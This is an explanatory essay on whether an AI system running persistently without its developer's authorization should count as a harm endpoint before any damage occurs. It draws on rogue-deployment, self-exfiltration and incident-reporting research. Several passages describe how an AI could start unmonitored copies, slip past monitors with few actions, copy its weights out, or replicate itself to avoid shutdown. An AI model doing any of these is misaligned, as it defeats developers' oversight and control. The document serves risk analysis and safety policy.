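# Unsanctioned autonomous AI operation as a harm endpoint before any damage occurs

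## What a harm endpoint is and why its placement matters

A harm endpoint is the outcome that a risk assessment counts as the harm, and the assessment follows the chain of events no further. An engineer assessing a chemical plant might stop at the escape of a gas, at the first injury, or at some number of deaths. People who assess advanced AI systems have to make the same choice, with far fewer past accidents to guide them. One proposal places the endpoint at the moment an AI system runs persistently in a way its developer has not authorized, whatever the system does next. Under this proposal, the harm that the assessment is meant to prevent can occur before anyone has died or lost money.

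### Where a chain of events stops

A threat model describes how something could go wrong. It names an actor, a capability of that actor, a sequence of events the capability allows, and an outcome. For example, a burglar who can pick locks enters a house at night and leaves with the silver. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a risk scenario as a "logically ordered chain of events" from a single hazard to a concrete harm. It says the analyst should also list the conditions that must hold beforehand and mark where a safety barrier might work or fail.

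Writers disagree about whether the actor has to be hostile. Touzet and colleagues reserve the term "threat modeling" for cases that usually involve an adversary who intends harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term, arguing that some AI risks have no clear threat actor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses a broader definition that includes any way a system could "otherwise cause harm". The broader definition suits cases where the AI system itself is the actor, because an analyst can describe what the system does without first deciding whether it intends anything.

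Every effect has further effects, so an analyst has to choose where to end the chain. A burglary leads to an insurance claim, then a higher premium, and perhaps a move to another town. In AI, analysts usually choose an endpoint far along the chain. Chin's pathway for a sudden loss of control runs from a superintelligent system to human extinction. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires that someone can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm" before OpenAI tracks a capability.

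Safety engineers often draw the whole chain as a bow-tie, with threats on the left, consequences on the right, and a "top event" in the middle. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Top event* describes this as the point where people lose control of a hazard. In its example of driving on a busy motorway, the top event is losing control of the car, before the car has hit anything. For chemicals, the middle event is commonly a loss of containment, according to *Critical event (CE) (in the bow-tie)*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA). Analysts must use judgment in placing the top event, and the Civil Aviation Authority advises them to try moving it left or right if the diagram fails to examine the risk that interests them.

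Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie diagram for AI. The event at the center is a human losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. The consequences are on the right, where the agent acquires new resources and a global catastrophe may follow. An ordinary bow-tie analysis continues through to these consequences. The proposal to treat unauthorized operation as the harm uses an event from the middle of the diagram as the endpoint.

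### A leak that injured nobody

In March 2023, chlorine gas leaked at a factory in Westlake, Louisiana, that makes swimming pool chemicals. According to local coverage gathered by Chemical Facility Security News (2023), a blog on the regulation of such plants, the gas apparently came from a pipeline leading into the plant. Residents were warned to shelter indoors, and traffic was diverted from the nearby interstate. No injuries were reported.

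The leak illustrates the basic terms. A hazard, in the standard definition that Chin adopts, is a potential source of harm, so the chlorine was a hazard even before it leaked. Harm is the damage itself, to people, property or the environment. Severity is how bad that damage is. Its dimensions include the number of people affected, the geographic scale and whether the damage is reversible, according to the OECD's explainer *Name it to tame it*. Risk combines the severity of harm with its probability.

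Westlake was a near miss, which the University of Leeds' *Definitions* describe as an unplanned event that causes no injury, damage or ill health "but could do so". (A strict reader might object that a closed highway costs people something. Near misses are seldom perfectly clean.)

Definitions of "incident" differ. At Leeds, a near miss is one kind of incident. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as an event that leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as one that could plausibly have done so, including a near miss. By analogy, Westlake would be an incident under the Leeds definition and a hazard under the OECD paper's. A count of "AI incidents" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the counter used.

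Regulators disagree in the same way, and the difference determines which releases companies must report by law. Under the rules in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Emergency Release Notifications*, a facility must notify the authorities immediately once a set quantity of a listed substance escapes within 24 hours, even if no one is injured. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2022) requires operators to report within eight hours, but only if the release causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. Chemical Facility Security News judged that the Westlake leak probably fell under the EPA's rules but not the Board's.

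Each rule covers some releases that the other does not. The Board disregards quantity, so a release too small to report to the EPA must still be reported to the Board if it kills a worker. The difference makes sense because the agencies use reports for different purposes, and an endpoint that suits one may not suit the other. The EPA's rules exist so that officials and first responders can decide whether to act, and a report made after the injuries is of little use for that. The Board needs to decide whether to open an investigation, and its legal remit covers only releases that did serious damage.

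British law takes a position between the two. *The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013* cover any unintentional escape of a substance that "could cause personal injury". *Dangerous occurrences*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, suggests applying this by asking whether the escape exposed people to a significant risk or foreseeably could have. Another entry in the guidance is closer to the AI case than any gas leak is, because it covers a dangerous thing that stays active after its authorized period ends. Industrial radiographers use a radioactive source that moves out of its shield for a set time and then returns. If it fails to return by the normal means, the operator must report it, whether or not the radiation reaches anyone.

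### Weights, agents and permission

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Weights do nothing by themselves. To run a model, someone loads the weights onto suitable computers and supplies an input, from which the computers calculate an output. This step is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Unlike chlorine, weights can be copied while the original stays in place, so a model can escape without anything going missing.

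An AI agent is a system built around such a model that can use tools and carry out long tasks. Bengio and colleagues define it by its ability to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight", such as by creating files, acting on the web or delegating work to other agents. An agent can give a bad answer, as a chatbot without tools can, but it can also start a program, spend money or launch another agent, so it can be the actor in a threat model.

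Whether an agent has permission to do these things depends on whose permission counts. The developer designs, builds or adapts the model, the deployer puts a system based on it into operation, and the user gives that system tasks. These are often separate parties. Suppose a hospital deploys an agent licensed from a developer, and a nurse asks the agent to keep rearranging shifts overnight. The nurse has authorized the work, but the hospital may have a policy against it, and the developer may have no objection. If the agent continues for a week after the nurse cancels the task, it no longer has the user's permission, though the developer may still have no rule against what it is doing.

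The proposed endpoint, unsanctioned operation, is reached when an AI system runs and acts in a way its developer has not authorized. This test is fairly definite for a model whose weights stay on the developer's own computers, but much weaker for open-weight models, because their developers have already let anyone download the weights and run the model without oversight.

### One case, three endpoints

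In a hypothetical case, an AI developer's engineers use the company's own model as an agent to maintain its software. On day 1, the agent starts a second copy of itself on the company's computers. The copy works on a task that no engineer set, and the company isn't monitoring it. (The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris calls a deployment that lacks the developer's safety measures a rogue deployment.) By day 20, the copy has earned some money online and rents computers from a cloud company that takes it for an ordinary customer. On day 75, an action it takes in pursuit of its task brings down a hospital's network, and patients who need urgent treatment die.

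An assessor could place the harm endpoint at any of these events. Suppose that, before any of them happens, the assessor puts the chance of the first within a year at 10%, the chance of the second given the first at 20%, and the chance of the third given the second at 5%. These figures are invented, but any such assessment involves this kind of arithmetic.

| Endpoint | Reached on | Chance within a year | What the last step requires the assessor to estimate |
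|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs without permission | Day 1 | 10% | The agent's behavior and the developer's controls |
| The agent gains resources | Day 20 | 10% × 20% = 2% | How well it can earn money and pass as a customer |
| People come to harm | Day 75 | 2% × 5% = 0.1% | The defenses of hospitals and everyone else it might affect |

The same agent poses a 10% risk or a 0.1% risk, depending on the endpoint at which the assessor stops. If the company halts whenever the chance of the harm exceeds 1%, it halts under either of the first two endpoints and goes ahead under the third. The 0.1% also underestimates the danger to patients, because it covers only one route to harm. The copy could have damaged the hospital on day 2 without earning anything first, and a full assessment would have to add the risk from every such route.

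The endpoint's placement also determines which safeguards improve the score. If hospitals install better backups and halve the last probability, the third figure falls to 0.05% and the other two don't change. If the developer halves the chance that an agent starts unauthorized copies, all three figures fall by half. A late endpoint therefore lets a developer's score include other people's defenses, which the developer doesn't control and can't easily test. Including them may be fair, since the hospitals' backups do save lives, but the evidence for the estimate gets weaker with each step away from the developer's own computers.

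An early endpoint is easier to support with evidence, but its severity is harder to rate. The definition of risk that Touzet and colleagues take from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 combines the probability of harm with its severity. On day 1 nobody has come to harm, so on an ordinary reading there is no severity to enter. An assessor who stops there has two options. The first is to estimate what the copy would probably go on to do, which brings back the later steps that choosing an early endpoint was supposed to make unnecessary. The second is to count unsanctioned operation as severe in itself, which needs an argument.

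Suppose an engineer finds the copy on day 10 and shuts it down. Under the first endpoint, the company has a harm to record. Under the third, it has a near miss, which it may not record, and a regulator who counts harms will count none. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats this choice, which it calls "level of risk materialization", as one of seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. The Health and Safety Executive collects reports of dangerous occurrences so that authorities can learn what happened and why, and help prevent accidents. The same reason applies here, since nobody wants to wait for injuries to learn about a serious enough hazard.

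If no engineer finds the copy, a duty that begins only with injury may never reach the party who could meet it. On day 75 the hospital sees a failed network and knows nothing of any agent. The developer's logs may hold traces of the copy but no record of the hospital. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give three conditions that together justify acting before anyone confirms harm: this split in visibility, a narrow window for intervention, and a high probability of severe, irreversible harm if nobody intervenes. They propose pre-harm triggers, rules that require escalation as soon as a certain type of event occurs. Their short list of such events includes a developer's loss of control. The precedent is in public health, where international rules oblige a country to report a single case of smallpox. In their reading, the AI reporting rules in the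 EU and California mostly apply only after harm has occurred.

An early trigger will sometimes catch agents that run without permission for mundane reasons, such as a scheduling error that leaves one working through a weekend. If a rule treats each of these cases as a catastrophe, people will soon ignore it. The EPA handles the equivalent problem by setting reportable quantities, which keep minor spills out of the emergency system. AI has no agreed equivalent. The proposed endpoint relies on the word "persistently" to exclude minor cases, and that word is much vaguer than a weight in pounds.

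Two questions remain open. The first is whether the event on day 1 should count as the catastrophe or only as a warning that one may be coming. The second is whether it matters that anyone notices, if unsanctioned operation is the harm. This question applies to the nine days before the engineer found the copy, and to the case in which no engineer ever finds it.

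## What counts as unsanctioned, autonomous and persistent operation

Both questions depend on an assessor being able to recognize the event on day 1, when an agent starts a second copy of itself on its developer's computers. Under the proposal, the operation must be unsanctioned (the developer has not authorized it), autonomous (no person is directing it) and persistent (it lasts). All three terms are imprecise. Earlier attempts to name the same danger relied instead on missing safeguards, a model's departure from its owner's servers, or its ability to survive on its own.

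### Missing safety measures

Shlegeris introduced the term "rogue deployment" in 2024 in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research. He meant a deployment of a developer's model "where the safety measures are absent". These are the measures a developer applies to every deployment of the model, including internal ones. One is trusted monitoring, in which a weaker model that the developer trusts reviews everything a stronger model does. Another is security that makes the weights hard to copy out.

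A rogue deployment is internal if the model runs inside the developer's datacenter, and external if it runs on hardware the developer doesn't control. The AI system, insiders or outside hackers can cause either kind, alone or together. The examples below follow Shlegeris's table.

| Who brings it about | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | It runs an unmonitored copy of itself | It copies its own weights out (self-exfiltration) |
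| An insider | An employee runs a private, unmonitored copy | An employee takes the weights out |
| An outside hacker | The hacker uses the model where it is | The hacker steals the weights |

Shlegeris suspected that the internal form was the bigger problem. Simple limits on how much data can leave a datacenter might stop the theft of weights, but they don't affect a copy that stays inside. But a developer that finds an internal copy can always shut it down, if necessary by turning off the whole datacenter. In a later note on the post, he still thought internal rogue deployments were probably more important than self-exfiltration for anyone trying to make a company's own use of AI agents safer.

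Permission plays no part in this definition, and neither does the identity of the culprit. An employee who overrides a safety step out of laziness creates a rogue deployment just as a spy does. An agent that ignores its instructions while every safety measure is working does not. This follows from the purpose of the category, which was to sort catastrophes into two groups: those that happen while all the safety measures are in place, and those in which someone or something first gets the model running without them. (Shlegeris calls that preliminary step an instrumental catastrophe, as opposed to the terminal catastrophe it makes likely.)

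### Was the monitor absent or just bad?

A reader who replied to the post doubted that the two groups were separate. Suppose a user, or the AI itself, finds an input that makes the monitoring model approve everything. Shlegeris lists this as a catastrophe without a rogue deployment, since the monitor is still running. But the monitor no longer does anything useful, so in one sense the safety measure is absent. The reader saw no clear line between a measure that has been subverted and one that was never good enough.

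Shlegeris answered that he was asking whether the model had ended up in a system with a fundamentally different architecture from the one its developer designed. This test settles more cases than the reader thought. An engineer can check whether a model's outputs pass through the monitor, even without knowing how well the monitor works. Outputs that fool the monitor still pass through it, whereas a copy that an agent starts elsewhere in the datacenter bypasses it. The test is less clear if an agent changes the monitor's settings so that it skips one team's work, because people could disagree about whether such a small change to the design is fundamental. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 uses a looser test for the internal form, an instance running "with reduced safeguards". That test covers the settings change but doesn't specify how large the reduction must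 be.

The reader had a better point about the danger itself, expecting some strategies to exploit blind spots in the safety measures without any rogue deployment. Shlegeris expects a catastrophe under working safety measures to take many actions, each of which gives the developer another chance to notice, but those chances may not be independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI must take 100 suspicious actions and a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that the AI gets through all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If a single blind spot determines whether the monitor catches all of them or none, the probability is 95%.

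That seems right, and it limits what the proposed endpoint can cover. If its monitor is fooled, an agent could cause great harm while running only on the computers and for the hours that the company chose. An assessor who counted only unsanctioned operation would record nothing until the damage appeared.

### Leaving the server and surviving outside

A year before Shlegeris's post, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023) that the key question about misaligned models was whether they could copy their own weights to a server their owner doesn't control. He defined control as the ability to shut a model down, limit who uses it, move it and delete it. His rule of thumb for the near future was that owners control a model if it runs on their servers. He thought losing control this way would probably be irreversible, because copies are easy to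 make and hard to find.

This rule of thumb fails for an internal rogue deployment. The copy runs on the developer's own servers, so by the rule the developer controls it, but nobody can shut down a program they don't know about. Leike partly allowed for this by claiming only that control lets a developer stop a model "once you notice".

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which it defines as a combination of four abilities: making money, using it to get more computing power, installing and improving itself on new systems, and changing strategy when one fails. METR deliberately left escape out of the definition so that the threshold would still be informative if somebody leaked or stole the weights, since the model then wouldn't need to escape. Leike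 considered these skills relevant only after a model had escaped or its developer had released it, and he expected them to be easier for a model than escaping.

Both of these are capabilities, which a model can have without using. A harm endpoint has to be an event. METR's rogue replication threat model, from November 2024, comes closer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as treating autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. But that describes a later stage than day 1 of the hypothetical case. The copy earns nothing until day 20, and nobody is trying to shut it down because nobody knows about it.

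More recent lists of threats include both internal and external forms but treat them differently. Anthropic's February report has separate pathways for "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" and "persistent rogue internal deployment", and Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, keeps both. Google DeepMind classes a hidden internal deployment as "loss of control" but the exfiltration of weights as "direct harm", according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). The three conditions have the advantage of applying both inside and outside the datacenter.

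### Whose authorization

An investigator establishes that an operation is unsanctioned by comparing what the developer permitted with what ran. Launch approvals, access permissions, task instructions and written policies show what was permitted, and logs of computer use and of calls to the model show what ran. For the copy on day 1, the key evidence would be a running program not covered by any approval.

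A company may come across this evidence by accident. Anthropic observes that chips suitable for running its models are so valuable that many of its staff might notice and investigate unexpected use, but it considers this only a weak mitigating factor. A rogue deployment may not need its own chips, because it could use special privileges on the company's ordinary interface to the model, where fewer people could notice unusual traffic.

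Even with perfect logs, the investigator has to decide whose approval counts as the developer's. Shlegeris's examples include senior leaders who use the model in a power struggle with colleagues or with a government. If a chief executive's word is enough, any secret deployment the chief executive orders is sanctioned. A better test is whether the deployment went through the procedure the company set for everyone, including its leaders. Approval that an agent obtains by misdescribing its plans shouldn't count either, because the person approved something else.

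A developer doesn't approve each task that a customer gives an agent. The developer's terms allow customers to set tasks within certain limits, and presumably to end them. On this reading, the hospital agent that rearranges shifts loses the developer's authorization when the nurse cancels the work, because it had that authorization only through the nurse and the hospital. If the terms don't mention cancellation, an assessor has to work out what they imply, and two careful assessors might disagree.

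The condition works better if it covers only the rules about the agent's own running: which copies may run, on whose computers, for how long, with what access and under what monitoring. Read literally, it would cover the breach of any rule, and an endpoint that counted a rude email to a customer along with the hidden copy would be worthless. Breaking other rules during a sanctioned run may be very serious misconduct, but it belongs under a different heading.

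### How much autonomy

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and carry out actions independently. The software around the model can reduce autonomy by stopping at checkpoints where a person must approve the next step. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) likewise places companies' in-house AI systems on a spectrum, from small self-contained projects to future arrangements in which AI runs very large parts of the company's work. Because a spectrum has no natural cut-off, anyone using the endpoint must choose the level of autonomy at which it applies.

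What an agent did without a human decision matters more than how long it went without one, though logs can show both. An agent that writes code all night but waits for approval before spending money is autonomous in writing code but not in spending. For this endpoint, the most important decisions are whether and where the system continues to run.

The word "autonomous" can also refer to how an operation began. In one experiment by Air and colleagues, researchers gave an agent a single prompt telling it to copy itself onto another computer. Over the next 2 hours and 41 minutes it did so, the copy did the same, and so on along a chain of four machines on three continents, with no human intervention. The researchers had made the machines easy targets, and they ended the experiment there. The operation was autonomous in the sense that nobody directed the steps, although the idea came entirely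 from people. (It was also sanctioned, at least by the people running it.)

Requiring that the AI act on its own initiative would make the condition very hard to establish. An investigator would have to rule out every prompt, employee and hacker that might have caused the agent to start the operation. Leike noted that a model might exfiltrate itself because someone told it to, and from the outside this could look the same as a model doing so unprompted. It is simpler to ask only whether a person is directing or approving the steps now. The investigator should still record who started the operation, since a company defends itself differently against spies and misaligned models, but that record isn't needed to decide whether the endpoint has been reached.

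### How long is persistent

Anthropic gives one of the few explicit thresholds for persistence. A footnote in its February report classes rogue deployments that last "less than a few days" as transient, and places them under the pathway for targeted sabotage of safety research rather than the one for persistent deployments. A threshold in days is appealing because an investigator needs only a start time and an end time to apply it, if the logs are intact.

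Clock time is a poor measure of what an AI system can get done. A thousand chips running for six hours provide 6,000 chip-hours, more than eighty times the 72 that one chip provides in three days. Yet only the single-chip run comes near a threshold of a few days. The chain of copies that Air and colleagues produced took less than three hours.

An assessor could fix this problem by setting the threshold in chip-hours instead, but that would still miss something people probably mean by "persistent", which is that the program doesn't go away by itself. A program that stops when its job ends is different from one that starts again after somebody restarts the machine or deletes one of its copies. Air and colleagues make the related point that nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single place, because every copy has to be disabled. Evidence of this kind of persistence is harder to get, since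 the investigator must find out what the program would have done if nobody had interfered.

The most workable rule is probably to count an operation as persistent if it exceeds a fixed limit on time or computing, or if it can restart or replace itself without an authorized person's help. Someone still has to choose the limits. When one short run launches another, the investigator should treat them as a single operation that began with the first.

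Stolen or self-exfiltrated weights are likely to persist outside the developer's computers because, as Leike argues, copies are hard to find. The model may not keep running, though. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that a self-exfiltrated model would shut down for lack of money or because of technical errors. Weights that sit unused on a disk don't reach the endpoint, although a criminal could still find and use them.

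### Six hard cases

The two approaches disagree about several cases that a real assessor could plausibly meet.

| Case | Is it a rogue deployment in Shlegeris's sense? | Does it meet the three conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| People steal the weights and use the model | Yes, an external one | No, unless they leave an agent to work alone |
| An employee skips the monitoring | Yes, an internal one | Only if the agent then works alone for long enough |
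| A monitored agent runs on after its task has ended | No | Yes, if it lasts |
| An unmonitored copy runs briefly on a few chips | Yes, an internal one | No, unless it can restart itself or leads to a longer run |
| A user's authorized agent breaks the developer's rules | No, if the safety measures stay in place | No, unless the rules concern its own running |
| Someone runs openly released weights | The definition doesn't fit | Usually not, because the developer allowed it |

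A gang that uses a stolen model to write fraudulent emails has committed theft and fraud, and an assessment can count both without a new endpoint. If the gang instead sets up an agent to earn money unattended, the operation could be unsanctioned, autonomous and persistent even though the AI did nothing to escape, and an assessor who watches only for self-exfiltration would miss it. This possibility should be taken seriously because, as METR's 2023 paper points out, people who hold the weights can retrain the model to get the most out of its abilities.

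The three conditions look most arbitrary when an employee is careless. Suppose a researcher switches off a slow monitor to meet a deadline, then directs the agent all afternoon. Shlegeris's definition applies at once, but the three conditions don't, because a person is directing the work. They do apply if the researcher then goes away for a long weekend and leaves the agent running. This is more dangerous because an agent that nobody is watching has more opportunity to do something unexpected. Motive makes no difference under either approach. The reader who criticized Shlegeris's post raised the case of an employee who sincerely believes an unauthorized run would be good for the world and can argue for it persuasively. Shlegeris agreed that such cases matter.

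The three conditions cover more than Shlegeris's definition does, most clearly when an agent keeps running after its task ends. The activity was allowed at first, but the permission ran out, as with the radiographer's source that fails to return to its shield. Shlegeris's definition leaves out forgotten scheduled jobs of this kind because it excludes any agent that the safety measures still cover.

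Other agents keep running for reasons that look less innocent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process periodically scales down the services an agent has deployed, to reclaim resources. The test checks whether the agent will replicate itself under this threat of termination. An agent at a real company might have instructions to keep a service available. If it responded to similar cuts by setting up copies elsewhere, it would be following its instructions and defeating a control at the same time. Unless the company has explicitly allowed this, an assessor should treat the control as the limit of what the company authorized, because a general instruction to keep something running is not permission to overrule the people or process in charge of the computers.

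Shlegeris thinks the brief run on a few chips matters more than its size suggests. In his post, rogue deployments range from one that uses computing time meant for an approved training run to one that uses most of a datacenter unnoticed. He thinks as little as ten chips for an hour could allow thousands of unrestricted actions in a row, which a model might use to look for a way to set up a longer-lasting deployment. If it succeeds, the whole operation counts from that first hour under the rule about linked runs. If it fails and leaves nothing behind, the endpoint isn't reached, but the developer has learned that its model tried, and any sensible company would investigate that as urgently as a success.

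In the fifth case, a shop owner asks an agent to collect competitors' prices, and the agent breaks into a competitor's database to get them. It has broken the developer's rules and probably the law, but it is still running where the developer expects, for a customer the developer accepted, with the usual monitoring. If it also installed a copy of itself on the competitor's computers, the breach would concern the agent's own operation, and the case could meet the endpoint. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the economist Samuel Hammond draws a similar line between an AI that merely misbehaves and a "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. His definition is narrower than the three conditions because it excludes internal rogue deployments, which never leave the developer's servers.

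Neither approach works for openly released weights, which Leike described as "already exfiltrated with their release". The developer's monitoring doesn't cover downloaded copies, so Shlegeris's definition, read literally, would count every private copy as a rogue deployment, even one on a student's laptop. The three conditions may instead be too narrow, because the developer has allowed anyone to run the model. Even an agent that spreads from computer to computer may then count as sanctioned, unless the license forbids that use. Such spread is no longer a remote possibility, since models copied their own weights in experiments by Air and colleagues. Those models were all open-weight, and the most successful did so in a third of the attempts it didn't refuse.

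For open models, the obvious fix is to ask whether the computers' owner has given permission. This test would cover an agent that spreads by breaking in, but not one that rents computers under a false name and pays on time, unless the false name voids the owner's consent.

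## The case for counting it as a catastrophe before harm

An assessor who can recognize unsanctioned operation still has to decide how bad it is. On day 1 of the hypothetical case, the agent's hidden copy has hurt nobody, and the hospital won't lose its network until day 75. The argument for treating day 1 as the catastrophe has four steps:

1. Causing a catastrophe takes an AI system many actions, but starting to run without authorization takes few.
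2. Once the system is running without safety measures, a catastrophe is much harder to prevent.
3. The harm that follows may be invisible to the developer, or irreversible.
4. Assessors should therefore assign the severity of a catastrophe when the operation starts, whatever the system goes on to do.

Shlegeris's post on rogue deployments supplies the first two steps, and Gomez and colleagues' work on incident reporting gives good support for the third. The conclusion about severity goes further than either source.

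### Few actions or many

In the Redwood Research post, Shlegeris argues that causing a catastrophe is fundamentally hard, because gaining enough wealth, weapons or influence to matter globally requires doing things that people find very difficult. An AI system could do it with a few actions far beyond human ability or with a great many ordinary ones, and he expects the first very powerful models to need the second approach. He thinks starting a rogue deployment is easy by comparison, since twenty or so lines of simple code might be enough if a model has direct access to its own weights and to spare computing power.

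Suppose a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each suspicious action. An AI that needs 100 such actions to cause a catastrophe has only about a 0.6% chance of completing them undetected. If it can start an unmonitored copy of itself in three actions, it has about an 86% chance (0.95 cubed) of doing so undetected, and the copy can then take the 100 actions with no monitor. In this example, a developer that watches only for the final catastrophe would miss the three actions its monitor could have caught.

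The premise depends heavily on access, though. An agent that never touches the weights can't start a copy of itself in twenty lines, and Shlegeris says that whether internal rogue deployment is even a problem depends on the kind of access an AI needs for its work. A company could make the first premise false by restricting that access. (Some routes to catastrophe may also take few actions and involve no rogue deployment, such as sabotaging the training of a successor model.)

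Even where the premise holds, the ease of bringing about the event makes it more likely but no more severe. If anything, ease counts slightly against a high severity rating, because weak and aimless systems will also complete something that takes three actions, and they may account for most of the cases an assessor sees.

### What gets harder afterwards

Shlegeris calls the two stages instrumental and terminal catastrophes. A terminal catastrophe is the end state that people wanted to avoid. An instrumental catastrophe is an event that puts the situation out of their control, making a terminal catastrophe likely and much harder to prevent. His central example of an instrumental catastrophe is the establishment of a rogue deployment. His examples of terminal catastrophes include an AI or another adversary amassing power, launching nuclear weapons or starting a war, so even the patient deaths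 on day 75 might not be severe enough to count.

Shlegeris does not count day 1 as a catastrophe, although the word appears in both terms. He says he sometimes uses it to include an AI's escape from its datacenter, but in this post he reserves it for "the end result that we find unacceptable". His concept therefore supports the first two premises but not the conclusion. An instrumental catastrophe is bad because of what it makes likely, so if people found a way to rule out the terminal catastrophe, a rogue deployment would be only a nuisance.

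He uses the distinction in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He thinks developers should first show that the AI won't directly cause a catastrophe while the safety measures are in place, and then show that no rogue deployment will happen while they are in place. People often leave the second part to a company's security staff, which he considers a mistake. A developer that followed this advice would work to prevent rogue deployment in its own right, without having to decide whether it was as bad as a war.

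Preventing harm becomes harder once nobody controls an AI, but how much harder varies enormously. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) draws on the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers AI systems that nobody controls any longer, if regaining control would be "extremely costly" or impossible. In the "extremely costly" cases, responders would have to cut the AI off from the infrastructure it depends on, including datacenters, networks and electricity. The mildest responses to a hostile system are closer monitoring and isolating particular targets. In the most drastic, governments shut down power and production and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Even that might not work, because a contained system could have left dormant copies on other devices, and restoring services too early would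 put responders back where they started.

The copy on day 1 fits neither of these categories. An engineer who finds it can probably stop it from a desk, so by this definition nobody has lost control yet. The second premise is strong for a capable system that has spread across many owners' computers and weak for one program on its developer's own machines, but both can meet the three conditions for unsanctioned operation. Preparation also matters. Gruetzemacher argues that security engineering, such as physical shutdown mechanisms for energy infrastructure that only people control, could turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones.

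*The date of AI Takeover* argues more generally for planning around the point of no return, when people can no longer significantly reduce the risk. That point may come years before the AI visibly takes power. If day 1 were that point, it would be natural to call it the catastrophe, since people could do little to change what followed.

But Kokotajlo's examples involve no unsanctioned operation. In one, a very capable AI is still confined, but other groups are about to build their own and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. In another, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that nobody with power will take the risk seriously. The point of no return could come well before any AI runs without permission, or long after one does.

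A commenter on the post objected that a point of no return depends on the means available to intervene, just as whether it is too late to catch a falling ball depends on how strong the net is. Day 1 may be close to the last chance for a company that never checks what is running on its computers, but a company that checks every night has many chances after that.

### Out of sight or beyond repair

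In the hypothetical case, neither the hospital nor the developer can see both the agent and the damage. Gomez and colleagues call the general problem "detection asymmetry". They argue that for most types of AI incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the early stages, and developers have the least institutional incentive to report them.

Other people may have to work backwards from the damage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, a US research organization, in which participants played senior national security officials. They had to work out what a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents meant for US security and recommend a response. In a real attack of this kind, the best clue to its origin might be in a developer's logs from weeks earlier.

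The other half of the premise is irreversibility. Gomez and colleagues divide it into four layers: whether people can contain the event, restore control, restore the technical systems, and return society to its earlier state. Recovery can be possible in one layer but not in another. After day 75, the hospital may restore its network from backups within a week, but nobody can undo the harm to the patients. If the copy's weights have also reached unknown computers, containment may be impossible even though every technical system is working again.

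All of this is persuasive about timing, since a duty to act that begins only after visible harm will sometimes begin too late. But the premise is only that the harm *may* be invisible or irreversible. A developer that can't see what happens downstream can't tell whether any harm occurred. Suppose the copy had spent ten weeks repeating an old calculation. The developer would have been just as ignorant, and that ignorance would have been a good reason to alert someone able to look, but not evidence of a catastrophe.

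### A trigger that doesn't wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues turned this reasoning about timing into a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They drew 27 candidate considerations from AI regulation, incident databases and established frameworks in other fields, then reduced them to eight criteria that an assessor applies in order.

The first two are filters, in which the assessor asks whether AI was a causal factor and whether an existing exclusion applies, such as one for military use. The third is the pre-harm trigger, which applies if a model has assisted with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if model weights have been exfiltrated, or if the developer has lost control. Any of these leads to immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.

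If the trigger doesn't apply, the assessor checks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and, if there are any, assesses them together. For the fifth criterion, the assessor categorizes harm that has already occurred, then checks whether it reaches one of the top two levels on a five-level severity scale. The sixth criterion is whether containment needs international coordination, and the seventh is whether permanent damage in one country has effects in others. The last covers near misses that revealed a weakness other developers or countries might share.

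The procedure gives each incident one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed. Gomez and colleagues applied the procedure to ten incidents.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
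| Users made non-consensual sexual deepfakes on a huge scale | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| An AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | None given for this case |
| Authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
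| A military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Outside the scope |
| A developer allegedly failed to warn authorities about a violent user | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
| A Russian agency funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate | Linked incidents, spread and irreversibility |
| A network of websites seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Linked incidents, spread and irreversibility |

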